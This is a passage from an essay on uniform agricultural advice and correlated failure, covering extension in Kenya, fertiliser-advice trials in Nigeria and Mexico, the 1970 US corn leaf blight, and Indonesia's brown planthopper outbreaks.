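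Farmers also had little influence over the content. Information was supposed to travel in both directions, but in Kenya farmers had no part in developing the messages or choosing the topics. They wanted advice on complicated practices and got simple rules, mostly about maize. They preferred demonstrations, whereas agents preferred home visits. Researchers had little reason to respond even when a complaint reached them, because their careers depended on recognition from other scientists.

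Gautam did not measure what the best advice would have been on each farm, so it is harder to establish how much of the failure came from giving everybody the same messages. One sign that uniform messages contributed is that poorer farmers were less satisfied than better-off ones, and wanted cheaper methods, help with selling their crops, and information about crops that wealthier farmers didn't grow. In Kenya 81% of farmers had less than two hectares, so the farmers whom the messages suited least may well have been the majority. Advice can suit the majority badly when advisers learn mostly from an unrepresentative group, in this case the better-off farmers whom agents preferred to visit. The uniform timetable also did some damage, since it prescribed the same frequency of visits where there was plenty to teach and where agents had run out of new things to teach. CGIAR, the international network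 of agricultural research centres, similarly concluded from research between 2012 and 2021 that efforts to improve extension often copy a "best practice" model that suits local conditions poorly.

But uniform content can't be a sufficient explanation. Before T&V, from 1965, Kenya's extension service promoted hybrid maize across the country through demonstrations and field days, and by 1977 half of the smallholders were growing it. The message was much the same everywhere, but it was new and right for many farmers. Contact farmers can also be effective. Behaghel, Gignoux and Macours, in *Social Learning in Agriculture*, found that a simple contact-farmer scheme raised the revenues of dairy farmers in Uganda without paying the contact farmers. Regular support from professional extension staff seems to have been part of the reason it worked.

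The harm was mainly to the public budget. Farmers who never met an agent got nothing from the spending, and few of the others followed the advice closely enough for a mistake in it to spread.

### An app for rice growers in Nigeria

Fertiliser is profitable only on some plots, so an obvious way to improve on the standard message is to advise each farmer about their own field. Phones and cheaper soil tests have made this affordable, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials.

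In *One Size Fits All?* (2021), Arouna, Michler and colleagues tested RiceAdvice in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria. RiceAdvice is a phone app that works out a fertiliser plan for an individual rice grower. According to AfricaRice, a rice research centre, the trial covered 700 households in 35 villages, and the researchers randomly assigned whole villages to three groups. Farmers in 17 villages received the federal ministry's general recommendation, those in 13 received the app's advice, and those in five received the app's advice and all the fertiliser it recommended.

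Farmers who received only the app's advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%. Arouna and colleagues conclude that personal advice could raise production without necessarily increasing total fertiliser use, so much of the benefit may come from using the same fertiliser better. Results from the five villages that also got free fertiliser instead show what farmers could do with the advice if money were no obstacle.

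Both groups in the comparison between the app and the ministry's advice got a recommendation, so the gain isn't simply the effect of hearing from an adviser. But advice was assigned by village, so the main result compares 13 villages with 17, a much smaller experiment than 700 households suggests. The trial also cannot show whether the app did better because it gave different farms different advice or because the ministry's figure was wrong for Kano as a whole. If the figure was wrong for the whole state, as Kenya's official package was for Busia, one better recommendation might have achieved a good part of the 7% gain.

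### One plot or the whole neighbourhood in Mexico

To test whether plot-specific advice is worth having, a trial has to give one group of farmers advice for their own plots and another group the best advice for their area. Corral, Giné and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such trial, with maize growers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala (*Autonomy and Specificity In Agricultural Technology Adoption*, 2020).

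Their sample was 678 farmers without irrigation, in 26 clusters of neighbouring localities. The researchers took soil from a plot on every farm and sent it to a well-known laboratory, which calculated the fertiliser needed for a harvest of 4.5 tonnes per hectare. Some farmers then received a recommendation based on their own soil. Others received one based on the average of the soil tests in their cluster, and the researchers told them so. Both came with free training sessions and field visits. Three of the four advised groups also got a grant of 2,000 pesos (about $150) to spend at a fertiliser dealer, and one of those three could spend it on any inputs. A fifth group received nothing until the following year.

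The grant affected uptake far more than whose soil the advice was about. The table shows the approximate shares of farmers who rented the recommended precision drill, which sows seed and places fertiliser in one pass, and who bought the first of two recommended batches of fertiliser.

| Soil results used | Grant | Rented the drill | Bought first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plot | Recommended inputs only | 75% | 81% |
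| Cluster average | Recommended inputs only | 84% | 90% |
| Cluster average | Any inputs | 72% | 97% |
| Cluster average | None | 8% | 7% |

Farmers with a grant harvested 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes per hectare (12 to 17%) more than farmers who received no advice, but their profits did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Advice without a grant had no significant effect on yields or profits, and did not change how much fertiliser farmers used. Advice for the farmer's own plot did no better on yields or profits than advice based on the cluster average, and farmers took up somewhat less of it.

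Corral and colleagues had expected the opposite, which was reasonable because neighbouring plots differed a great deal. Variation within clusters, which a cluster average cannot capture, made up 89% of the total for soil nitrogen and about four-fifths for phosphorus and potassium.

Price may be part of the explanation. If one plot lacks 20 kg of phosphorus and its neighbour has 20 kg too much, plot advice is for the first farmer to add 20 kg and the second to add none, an average of 10 kg. If the laboratory averages the two soils first, the surplus cancels the shortage, and the advice is for neither farmer to add any. Cluster advice was therefore cheaper to follow. A farmer in that group typically had to add 400 pesos to the grant to buy the second batch of fertiliser, against 700 pesos for a farmer with plot advice. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because farmers with plot advice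 were also less likely to be present when the trainer visited their field, and the visits were free.

Both kinds of advice corrected a larger mistake that farmers shared, which was using too much urea and too little potassium fertiliser. Before the trial, farmers used an average of 267 kg of urea per hectare, while the plot recommendations averaged about 151 kg and the cluster recommendations 139 kg. They also used less than a third of the recommended potassium fertiliser. The two sets of advice differed by only 12 kg of urea, compared with a gap of over 110 kg between either set and what farmers had been using. A later version of the paper, *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, reports that the programme reduced total fertiliser use without lowering yields and cut the associated greenhouse gas emissions by 14%. As in Busia, much of the available gain came from a better general recommendation.

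Corral and colleagues summarise mixed results from elsewhere. In the Indian state of Bihar, a large programme gave farmers soil results and fertiliser recommendations for their own plots, but they did not change how much fertiliser they used. They may not have understood or trusted the advice, or may have found the recommended mix too expensive. In western Kenya, plot-level soil information made farmers willing to pay more for inputs, but the researchers did not measure the effect on harvests. A trial in Tanzania combined soil tests with a grant for enough fertiliser to cover about 0.2 hectares. Fewer than 1% of the farmers there had used any fertiliser, so following the recommendations meant starting to use it, a much bigger step than changing the mix. Individual information about arsenic did work in Bangladesh. Families learn what they need to know directly from an arsenic test, whereas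 a soil result is useful only after a formula has converted it into a dose.

### When an average beats a test of one's own soil

Noise in the soil tests may also explain why plot advice did no better in Tlaxcala. A single sample represents a whole field imperfectly, so advice based closely on it will reproduce its errors.

Suppose a locality has 25 plots whose best nitrogen doses vary around the local average with a standard deviation of 20 kg. A soil test estimates each plot's best dose with a standard error of 30 kg, and errors are independent across plots. With squared loss, as in the earlier farm example, a farmer who follows the test has an expected loss of 30² = 900.

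If every farmer uses the average of the 25 results instead, most of the noise cancels, and its contribution to the loss falls to 900/25 = 36. But the common dose does not adjust for real differences between plots, which adds 20² × 24/25 = 384. The total is 420, less than half the loss when farmers follow their own tests.

In general, let τ be the standard deviation of the best dose between plots, s the standard error of a test and n the number of plots. The plot-level dose loses s², and the local average loses

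τ²(1 − 1/n) + s²/n.

The two are equal when s = τ, regardless of the number of plots, so the local average does better when the test noise is larger than the differences between plots.

A combination of the two does better than either. The adviser starts from the local average and moves part of the way towards the plot's own result, by the fraction τ²/(τ² + s²), which is small when the test is noisy and close to one when it is precise. With τ = 20 kg and 25 plots, the expected losses are:

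| Standard error of a test | Own test | Local average | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 100 | 388 | 81 |
| 20 kg | 400 | 400 | 208 |
| 30 kg | 900 | 420 | 302 |

These are averages over all the plots, so they hide the losses on unusual ones. For a plot that needs 60 kg less than the local average, using the local average gives a loss of about 3,600, while following its own 30 kg test gives a loss of 900. The combination moves only 31% of the way towards the test result, so the dose is about 42 kg too high on average and the loss is about 1,800. The method with the best average therefore gives this plot twice the loss of following its test alone. Taking a second soil sample wherever the first gives a surprising result would be a cheap way to reduce this, and would cut the loss from following the tests to 450.

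The same trade-off applies to an agency that sets doses from field trials, since dividing a fixed number of trials among many localities leaves only a few in each. More localized advice is worthwhile only if there is more data or the localities differ more.

This may or may not have happened in Tlaxcala. The 89% of nitrogen variation found within clusters includes any error in sampling the plots, so neighbours may have differed less than they appeared to. Other explanations are also possible. Yields change little near the best dose, so correcting a moderate error may not raise them much. Rainfall after July 2015 was below normal, which may have hidden any difference.

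Tailoring also left one source of error common to everybody in the trial. The laboratory used the same model to calculate every dose, whether for a single plot or a cluster, and aimed for the same harvest of 4.5 tonnes per hectare in normal weather. The researchers had chosen that target because the fertiliser for it would cost about what farmers were already spending. Yields before the trial had been about 2 tonnes per hectare. When the rains failed, the target was out of reach for farmers with either plot or cluster advice.

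## The southern corn leaf blight of 1970

Farmers in the Tlaxcala trial received different fertiliser doses that all depended on one laboratory's harvest target. American corn growers in 1970 also relied largely on one source, but this was much harder to see because they bought hybrids with different names from competing seed firms. Most of those hybrids had the same cytoplasm (the part of a cell outside its nucleus), which came from a single Texas variety. That summer a new strain of a minor fungus attacked plants with this cytoplasm, and the country lost about 15% of its most valuable crop.

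### Seed without detasselling

A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at its top and female flowers on its ears, so it can pollinate itself. To make hybrid seed, a firm grows two inbred lines side by side and harvests seed from one of them, the seed parent, which must get all its pollen from the other. Crews therefore had to pull the tassels off the seed parent by hand every summer, which was slow and expensive.

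Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this work unnecessary. Most of a corn plant's genes are in the nucleus and come from both parents. A few are in the cytoplasm's mitochondria, and the plant inherits these from its mother because pollen passes on almost no cytoplasm. In the Texas type, these mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making working pollen. The seed parent's offspring inherit the same cytoplasm and would normally be male-sterile too, leaving the farmer's field without pollen, so firms chose a pollen parent with a nuclear gene that restores fertility.

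Breeders could also convert almost any inbred line to Texas cytoplasm. They pollinated a Texas plant with the desired line, then pollinated the daughters with the same line for several generations. Each round halves what is left of the Texas plant's nuclear genes but keeps its cytoplasm, so the final plants are almost identical to the desired line except that they are male-sterile. Other kinds of male sterility existed, but according to Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, the Texas type became popular because it did not break down in hot weather. Seed firms used it widely from the early 1960s. Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*, estimates that 85 to 90% of American corn had Texas cytoplasm by 1970, and other estimates start at about 80%.

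### What the hybrids had in common

In the spring of 1970 Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that the hybrids differed genetically because breeders used many inbred lines, but that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform".

The number of hybrids could greatly overstate diversity. Suppose 100 hybrids each have 1% of the acreage. The effective number of types is one divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share, which gives 100 if each hybrid counts as a type. If 85% of the acreage has Texas cytoplasm and the rest has one normal type, counting by cytoplasm gives 1/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 1.3. Adding another 100 hybrids in the same proportions would double the first count but leave the second at 1.3. Counting AI products that run on the same underlying model overstates diversity in the same way.

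The second count was the one that mattered for southern corn leaf blight because of how the new strain of the fungus works. Scientists had described the disease in the 1920s, and its usual form, race O, did little damage in the United States. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013) reports that the new form, race T, has about 1.2 million extra letters of DNA, including genes for making a poison called T-toxin. The toxin targets a protein that corn with Texas cytoplasm makes. A rearrangement of mitochondrial DNA had created the gene for this protein from parts of three other genes. Because the gene is in the mitochondria, differences between hybrids in their nuclear genes gave little protection.

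Bauer argues that the disease needed a susceptible crop, a virulent fungus and suitable weather to spread so widely, and 1970 had all three. The fungus does best in warm, damp conditions, where it can produce a new generation every ten days. It appeared in southern Florida in February, covered the whole state by mid-June, and then moved north on moist winds into the Corn Belt, where farmers had already planted. In late August it reached Minnesota and Ontario. An Iowa farmer, Phil Specht, recalled in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) a neighbour driving over one hot Sunday that August to tell him that "the corn is dying". Drought held the disease back further west.

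### Warnings before 1970

Plant breeders in the Philippines saw the fungus badly damage some of their hybrids as early as 1957 and published reports in 1962 and 1965. The hybrids came from American inbred lines with Texas cytoplasm. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle 1985) describes how two American scientists responded. In 1963 Hooker tested the same lines with normal and Texas cytoplasm, found no difference, and did not publish the result. Donald Duvick of Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest hybrid seed firm, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no reported difference in the United States and suggested that the Philippine environment might be aggravating a slight loss of vigour.

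Hooker compared the right plants, but his tests did not include race T of the fungus, so they could show only that Texas cytoplasm was safe against the strains he used. Pathologists also had little reason to investigate further, because resistance to almost every disease they knew depended on genes in the nucleus.

More direct evidence came from Wisconsin, where a different fungus caused a new disease, yellow leaf blight. Gayle Worf recalls in the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that in seed fields in the wet spring of 1968, the seed-parent rows were badly blighted and the pollen-parent rows were almost healthy. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbred lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, and found that the Texas versions were susceptible and the normal ones resistant. That autumn Worf told a meeting of seed producers to go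 back to normal cytoplasm on vulnerable sites, and the main distributor of inbred seed, an Iowan, berated him. Worf wrote this account in 2020, so hindsight may have made the events seem clearer than they were.

Even people who worried about uniformity were focused on kinds other than shared cytoplasm. Browning (1969), in *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops*, warned that the Corn Belt relied on too few crops and that growers were moving from hybrids with four inbred parents to hybrids with only two. His introduction, dated September 1969, does not mention cytoplasm and describes corn as notably free from widespread epidemics.

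That same month Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois cornfield. But seed firms produce seed a year ahead, so the 1970 seed was already in storage. Hooker's paper describing the new race came out in August 1970, when the disease was in the Corn Belt.

A firm that took Worf's advice in 1968 would have had more time. Funk Brothers, an Illinois seed company, switched back to an older kind of hybrid that year, after noticing that the popular ones were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder kinds of blight. Any other firm that switched would have had to pay for detasselling while its competitors did not, and the only strong American evidence concerned a disease that was worst in cool, wet places.

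### What it cost and who absorbed it

In July 1970 forecasters expected an average corn yield of 83.1 bushels per acre (a bushel weighs about 25 kg). The actual yield was 71.7 bushels, 14% lower, and the national crop fell about 700 million bushels short of the forecast 4.8 billion. Bauer attributes this shortfall to blight and drought together. Later estimates of the loss to blight are similar. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts it at 15%, or $1 billion at the time, and a 2024 review puts it at 16%, or about $8 billion today. Doyle also gives 15% but puts the loss at 1.02 billion bushels, over 20% of the forecast.

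The average hides great differences between places. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and Shike reports yields of 10 to 15 bushels an acre in badly drained fields. But a commenter quoted in agro.biodiver.se's *Blight is right* (2012) once showed an audience of crop scientists an undated chart of some 70 years of American corn yields, and nobody could pick out 1970. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage. Weather also causes correlated error for farmers, and much more often. Planting seed with different cytoplasm cannot prevent a drought, but it would have prevented most of the losses from race T.

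Higher prices passed part of the loss on to buyers. On 17 August traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged a record 193 million bushels, and within four days corn futures had risen by 30 cents a bushel. Processors raised the prices of corn syrup and starch. Farmers gained from the higher price only if they still had corn to sell. An Indiana farmer who lost about half of 600 acres thought the harvest might not even pay for the fertiliser.

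The shortfall was larger than the 600 million bushels the country normally exported in a year, but it caused no food shortage. By 23 August the agriculture secretary had opened the government's corn reserves, and livestock farmers could feed their animals other grains. Doyle judges that the reserves could probably have absorbed two very bad years. The reserves didn't help farmers whose fields were ruined, but they limited how much those losses affected everyone else's food supply. Doyle quotes the biologist Garrison Wilkes's warning that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half of their calories from corn.

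### Why the recovery was quick

Seed firms still had corn with normal cytoplasm because they needed it to produce the Texas kind. A male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so a firm must also grow a fertile version of the same line, with normal cytoplasm, to supply pollen. These fertile versions resisted race T, so firms had to multiply seed they already owned and go back to pulling tassels, but they did not have to breed new lines, which might have taken ten years.

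Some seed firms grew extra seed that winter in Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina, but by Doyle's account there was enough resistant seed in spring 1971 for only about 23% of the crop. Shike says about half, but this includes partly resistant seed. Firms sold susceptible seed in western and northern states, where dry or cool weather had limited the blight, and offered many Midwestern farmers a mixture that was supposedly half resistant. One farmer who bought the mixture complained that less than half of his crop was healthy. A black market developed in which farmers paid two or three times the usual price, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload of seed.

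The weather probably did more than the new seed to prevent a second epidemic in 1971. The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than in 1970, but a warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July slowed the disease until much of the corn was nearly mature. In late August, under 20% of the corn in the area Bauer's team surveyed had moderate or severe infection, and average yields that year were the highest on record. By 1972 seed companies had enough resistant seed for all farmers. In South Africa, breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm after an outbreak in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of corn diseases in Africa.

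Oats had recovered from a similar disease even faster. In the 1940s Iowa farmers planted up to 98% of their oat acreage with descendants of Victoria, a rust-resistant variety, until a new fungus disease struck. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, reports that descendants of another variety, Bond, were already available. Iowa went from 86% Victoria types in 1947 to 95% Bond types in 1948. American chestnut trees had no such substitute. They varied a good deal genetically, as the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) notes, but they shared a susceptibility to another fungus, which virtually destroyed the species. Uniformity determined how much of the corn and oats was at risk in the first bad year. The damage to those crops lasted only a year or two because somebody had kept an alternative.

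### A blunder or bad luck

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, responded to the epidemic with *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). The report described American corn plants as having become "as alike as identical twins" and warned that most other major crops were vulnerable too. According to *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, the council's committee recommended growing more varieties of each crop widely, increasing the genetic differences between them, and putting more effort into collecting and storing types that were disappearing. In *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970-1971*, Ullstrup (1972) wrote, "Never again should a major cultivated species be molded into such uniformity".

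In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) argue that the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, and that the response was a good example of fast public research. They object to textbooks that describe the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who did not understand the dangers of uniformity. Pataky had earlier drawn the standard lesson, telling Shike that the blight taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". The two positions are compatible, because people can learn from an accident that was nobody's fault.

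Balint-Kurti and Pataky make the stronger case for the years before 1968. American scientists took the Philippine reports seriously enough to test them, and the tests found nothing. The defence is weaker for the last two years before the epidemic. By the autumn of 1968 Worf had shown that Texas cytoplasm made corn susceptible to one fungus. Victoria oats were also a precedent. Breeders had spread a gene in oats for its benefits, and it made the crop susceptible to a toxin-producing fungus closely related to the one that causes southern corn leaf blight.

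The fact that nobody could have predicted race T is a reason not to put over 80% of a crop on one cytoplasm, since diversity is most useful against unpredictable failures. A rough calculation suggests that the savings from Texas cytoplasm barely covered the eventual loss. Browning estimated in 1972 that 46 million acres had Texas cytoplasm, so a loss of $1 billion comes to about $22 an acre. The average price of hybrid seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974, and a bushel planted roughly five acres, so the increase was a little over $2 an acre. If all of it came from the return to detasselling, Texas cytoplasm had been saving about $2 an acre each year and needed about ten years to match the 1970 loss, which is roughly how long it had been in wide use. The true saving was probably smaller, because other costs and prices also rose in those years, but the loss from blight was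 smaller too, because drought accounts for some of the $1 billion.

No seed firm had to make that calculation, because the firms saved the cost of detasselling while the farmers lost the corn. Some Iowa farmers sued about sixty seed companies for roughly $100 million, alleging that the companies had known of the danger and not warned them. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled that the farmers could not sue as a group, and some of those who then sued individually got settlements that covered their court costs. Hooker maintained that the companies had not known in time.

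Farmers who planted susceptible seed also put their neighbours at risk. When Browning and colleagues at Iowa State University grew mixtures of oat varieties, susceptible plants had much less rust when surrounded by resistant plants than in a field of only susceptible ones. In later trials, they trapped spores downwind of each plot and found that mixtures of lines nearly identical except for their rust-resistance genes released about as few spores as a resistant variety. In 1970, most cornfields had few resistant plants to slow the fungus, and infected fields spread spores to neighbouring ones.

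Farmers who planted corn with normal cytoplasm were well protected. Terry Williams, a Pioneer scientist, had given his father enough seed of a new hybrid to plant 15 acres in Indiana. Pioneer had not yet converted the hybrid to Texas cytoplasm, and farmers drove from all over to see the healthy field. Many would presumably have paid extra for such seed if they had known the cytoplasm mattered.

The 1972 committee's first recommendation, to grow more varieties, would not have helped if firms had converted the new ones to Texas cytoplasm as well. The National Research Council's 1993 report says more exactly that uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable, and that quite different varieties are vulnerable if they share one trait that exposes them to the same disease. The risk then depends on how much land is planted with varieties that have that trait. This is hard for outsiders to find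 out because seed companies keep their sales figures and the pedigrees of their varieties confidential, and by 1993 the US agriculture department, among others, had stopped collecting figures on how much land each variety covered.

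## The rice package and the brown planthopper in Indonesia

In Indonesia, government advice to rice farmers helped turn a minor insect into the country's most destructive rice pest. From the late 1960s the government got farmers across the country to plant a few high-yielding varieties, apply fertiliser and spray insecticide on a fixed schedule. Harvests more than doubled, but the insecticide killed the predators of the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect about 3 mm long. Outbreaks followed in the 1970s and again in 1985 and 1986, just after the country had begun to grow all the rice it needed.

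### One package for the whole country

The programme was called BIMAS, from the Indonesian for "mass guidance". Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, describes it as a farm credit scheme at its core. Farmers who bought seed on credit from a village cooperative had to take the fertiliser and pesticide that came with it, and the recommendations were the same for the whole rice-growing area. By 1984 some 14,000 field workers were delivering this advice under the Training and Visit system. In some places village officials cut down the crops of farmers who had not planted the latest varieties.

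Indonesians call pesticide *obat*, which means medicine. The official advice was to spray on a fixed schedule, whether or not there were pests in the field. *Planthopper Outbreaks in Different Paddy Ecosystems in Asia* (Sogawa, 2015) reports that the government paid 85% of the cost. By the mid-1980s the subsidy cost over $150 million a year.

Average yields rose from about 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare, the highest in tropical Asia. Milled rice production rose from 11.4 million tonnes in 1968 to 25.9 million in 1984, according to the United Nations University's *Diminishing biotic diversity and increasing vulnerability*. Indonesia, the world's largest rice importer in the 1960s, became self-sufficient in 1984.

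The insecticide probably contributed little to this. Thorburn cites research in which doubling or tripling the nitrogen clearly raised the yields of the new varieties, while more insecticide made no measurable difference. Farmers got the whole package at once, along with better irrigation, so no one could tell from the national harvest which parts were responsible.

### How spraying made a pest

The two main textbooks on Asian rice pests from the 1960s did not even contain a picture of the brown planthopper. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs, but in an unsprayed field spiders and other predators eat most of the eggs and young. Most insecticides kill these predators but don't reach the planthopper's eggs, which are inside the leaf sheaths. The insecticides wear off before the eggs hatch, so the young emerge into a field with few enemies. Large numbers of planthoppers feed on the plants until whole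 fields turn brown and die, which farmers call hopperburn. Planthoppers also spread two viruses that can ruin a crop.

Planthopper numbers grow quickly because a generation takes only about 22 days. *How Rice Farmers Clean Up the Environment, Conserve Biodiversity, Raise More Food* (Kenmore, 1991) estimates that insecticide makes planthoppers more than ten times as likely to survive. Over two generations, a tenfold advantage becomes a hundredfold one. A farmer who saw more insects after spraying and followed the official advice would spray again.

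Winged planthoppers can also fly to other fields, so one farmer's spraying could add to the neighbours' losses. A farmer who declined to spray could not fully escape this strong form of coupling.

The other defence was resistant seed. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, which had produced the first of the new varieties, added genes that stop most planthoppers from feeding for long. But a few insects could still feed on these plants. Where farmers planted varieties with the same resistance gene over a wide area, the descendants of those few came to dominate the population.

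Kenmore argues that spraying speeds this up, because predators would otherwise kill most of the rare insects before they could multiply. Suppose that in an unsprayed field each female of the rare type leaves half a surviving daughter on average, and that spraying multiplies this number by ten. After five generations, 1,000 such females would become about 31 without spraying and about 3 million with it. The package included both insecticide and resistant seed to protect against pests, but the insecticide shortened the time that the seed's resistance remained effective.

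### The sequence of varieties

Each outbreak led the government to distribute a new variety.

| Variety | Widely planted | Resistance gene | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR26 | Mid-1970s | Bph1 | Planthoppers in most of East and Central Java could feed on it within three seasons |
| IR36 | From 1978–80 | bph2 | Covered over 70% of rice land in the early 1980s and stayed largely free of outbreaks |
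| IR42 | By 1982 | bph2 | Failed in North Sumatra in 1982 |
| Krueng Aceh and Cisadane | From 1981 | bph2 | Failed in Java in 1985–86 |
| IR64 | From about 1986 | Bph1 or Bph3 | Resisted outbreaks for over two decades |

The first serious infestation came in the 1974–75 season, when four varieties with no resistance covered about 53% of irrigated land. Kenmore puts rice losses in 1977 at over a million tonnes, enough to feed more than 2.5 million people. Sogawa's estimate of 350,000 tonnes covers only Java in the 1976–77 wet season. Indonesia again became the world's largest rice importer.

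IR36 ended these outbreaks and was the main variety behind self-sufficiency. But its grain was poor and its price fell, so farmers switched to Krueng Aceh and Cisadane, Indonesian varieties with higher yields and better prices. These varieties had the same resistance gene as IR36 but evidently lacked its other defences. By 1986 they covered over 70% of Java's rice fields. In Central Java the infested area grew from 80,000 hectares in 1985 to 200,000 in 1986. Thorburn estimates that planthoppers destroyed 275,000 hectares of Indonesian rice in two seasons.

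### Insecticide or uniform seed

Kenmore and Sogawa both consider insecticide the root cause of the outbreaks in Southeast Asia. Kenmore headed the rice pest programme of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which promoted less spraying, so he had a stake in the answer. Sogawa's best evidence is the history of IRRI's farm. Planthoppers first damaged rice there in 1964, two years after staff began spraying against another insect, the stemborer, and two years before IRRI released its first high-yielding variety. Severe outbreaks lasted from 1971 to 1976. They disappeared after the farm cut its insecticide use by at least 90%, which Sogawa says was the only change in crop management. IRRI's staff had used the chemicals expertly, so misuse can't explain the outbreaks.

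A 1991 comparison in Vietnam's Mekong Delta supports this. Researchers studied one sprayed field and two unsprayed ones, one of which got extra fertiliser. Planthoppers laid many eggs in the heavily fertilised field, but predators ate them, and only the sprayed field had a serious outbreak.

*Diminishing biotic diversity and increasing vulnerability* makes the strongest case against uniform seed. It argues that planting a small number of closely related varieties created the conditions for the damage, and that releasing one similar variety after another let the insect adapt. It also treats pesticide as a cause, and says that by subsidising it Indonesia in a sense paid for its own outbreak in the 1980s. Sogawa also thinks seed was the main cause in India, where planthoppers were already a pest and farmers had replaced resistant local varieties with susceptible new ones.

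Outbreaks in Indonesia seem to have needed both heavy spraying and a vulnerable variety. In the early 1980s most of the country's rice was IR36 and insecticide use was rising, but there were few outbreaks because planthoppers did poorly on IR36 even after they had overcome its main resistance gene. Cisadane, a vulnerable variety, fell from 48% of Central Java's rice area in 1985 to 27% in 1987, and the government stopped recommending it. Once farmers were spraying much less, they went back to it, and by 1991 it covered over 60% of the area. Planthoppers had already adapted to Cisadane, so less spraying is the most likely reason it did well again.

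Uniformity alone was therefore not enough to cause an outbreak. In the 1989–90 rainy season, three varieties covered 79% of Java's irrigated rice, yet planthopper damage was still falling. About three-quarters of Indonesia's high-yielding varieties came from the same maternal line, as most American corn had in 1970, but the outbreaks were linked to resistance genes and spraying. Insecticide seems to have mattered more for whether planthoppers multiplied, while uniform seed seems to have mattered more for how much of the country was at risk when they did.

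### Why past results looked good

An adviser tested on past harvests would have looked sound for most of this period. Before the programme, hardly anyone had sprayed rice on a national scale, so there was no record of the effects. By 1984 the country had had its largest harvest ever and almost four years with few planthopper problems. The varieties Krueng Aceh and Cisadane looked safe to recommend because they had the same resistance gene as IR36.

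In Indonesia the advice became worse as more farmers followed it, because widespread spraying and planting changed the insects and the predators around every field. The fertiliser package in Busia, by contrast, lost money in its first season and would have done so however many farmers used it. A trial on a few Indonesian farms could easily have missed the problem, because resistant plants on an isolated plot put little selection pressure on the insects of a whole district, and predators from unsprayed land nearby can move back in.

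The breeders' own test had a similar weakness. They exposed seedlings of different varieties to newly hatched planthoppers and kept those that suffered least. This measured resistance to the insects of the day, which wide planting would then change. Sogawa adds that the test rejected plants with weaker but more lasting defences, so it made varieties more fragile. Breeders had used two resistance genes in 19 IRRI varieties by 1980, and planthoppers soon overcame 16 of them. In laboratory selection experiments, planthoppers adapted to IR42 within five generations but had barely adapted to IR36 after more than 30. According to Sogawa, the gene in IR64 was already useless when IRRI released the variety, but its other defences protected it for two decades. (Kenmore says that IR64 had a newer gene.)

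Comparing sprayed fields with unsprayed ones would have been more informative than comparing one year's harvest with the last. In 1970 and 1971, surveys in West Java had already found ten times as many planthoppers in fields where farmers used insecticide. Those fields also had more stemborers, so the surveys couldn't isolate the effect of insecticide, but they were a good reason to run an experiment. Instead, as late as 1978, scientists advising IRRI and the World Bank concluded that Indonesia's biggest pest-control problem was that it needed more insecticide.

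### The 1986 decree

Officials did not like to report bad news, so estimates of crop damage shrank at each level on their way to the capital. President Suharto learned how bad the outbreak was only after farmers from his home village appealed to his brother and the national planning agency investigated. In October 1986 scientists brought matchboxes of insects and spiders to his office to explain what was happening.

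In November Suharto banned 57 pesticide products, containing 28 chemicals, from use on rice, and left only ten brands on the market. He also ordered that the number of pest observers be more than doubled and that resistant varieties be planted, and he made integrated pest management the national policy. This approach relies first on natural enemies, resistant plants and good cultivation, and uses insecticide only when someone has checked the field and found a need for it. The government phased out the subsidy by 1989.

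Farmers cut their insecticide applications from over four per season to fewer than 2.5. By 1990 rice production had risen by more than 12%, pesticide production had fallen by more than half, and the infested area had shrunk every year. The ban was probably a major cause of the decline in infestation, but not the only one, because farmers also got IR64 and buprofezin, a new chemical that stops young planthoppers from maturing and spares their predators. The figures are stronger evidence that the earlier spraying was unnecessary than that the ban reduced infestation.

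The recommendation of a replacement seed also involved pooling error. The government recommended IR64 in both Central and West Java, although Cisadane had never done as badly in West Java. In 1990 white stemborers damaged about 13,000 hectares in West Java. Stemborers were less than half as likely to survive on Cisadane as on IR64 during the crop's most vulnerable stage, so the farmers who had kept Cisadane lost much less.

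### Farmer field schools

The government first tried to teach integrated pest management through Training and Visit. It gave staff six days of training, produced thousands of leaflets and spent $4.19 million in seven months. The courses reached fewer than 10% of the 10,300 farmers they were meant for, and under a quarter of those who attended entered a rice field during the training. Farmers said they had learned little they could use.

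From 1989 the FAO and the planning agency tried a different approach, the farmer field school. About 25 farmers met weekly through a rice season of about twelve weeks. They often compared two plots, one sprayed according to the ministry's guidelines and one managed by their own decisions. Groups of five counted insects and spiders, noted the weather and the state of the plants, drew what they had seen and argued about what to do. Some farmers put netting over a rice plant to watch which insects ate which. Facilitators avoided answering questions directly so that farmers would work things out themselves.

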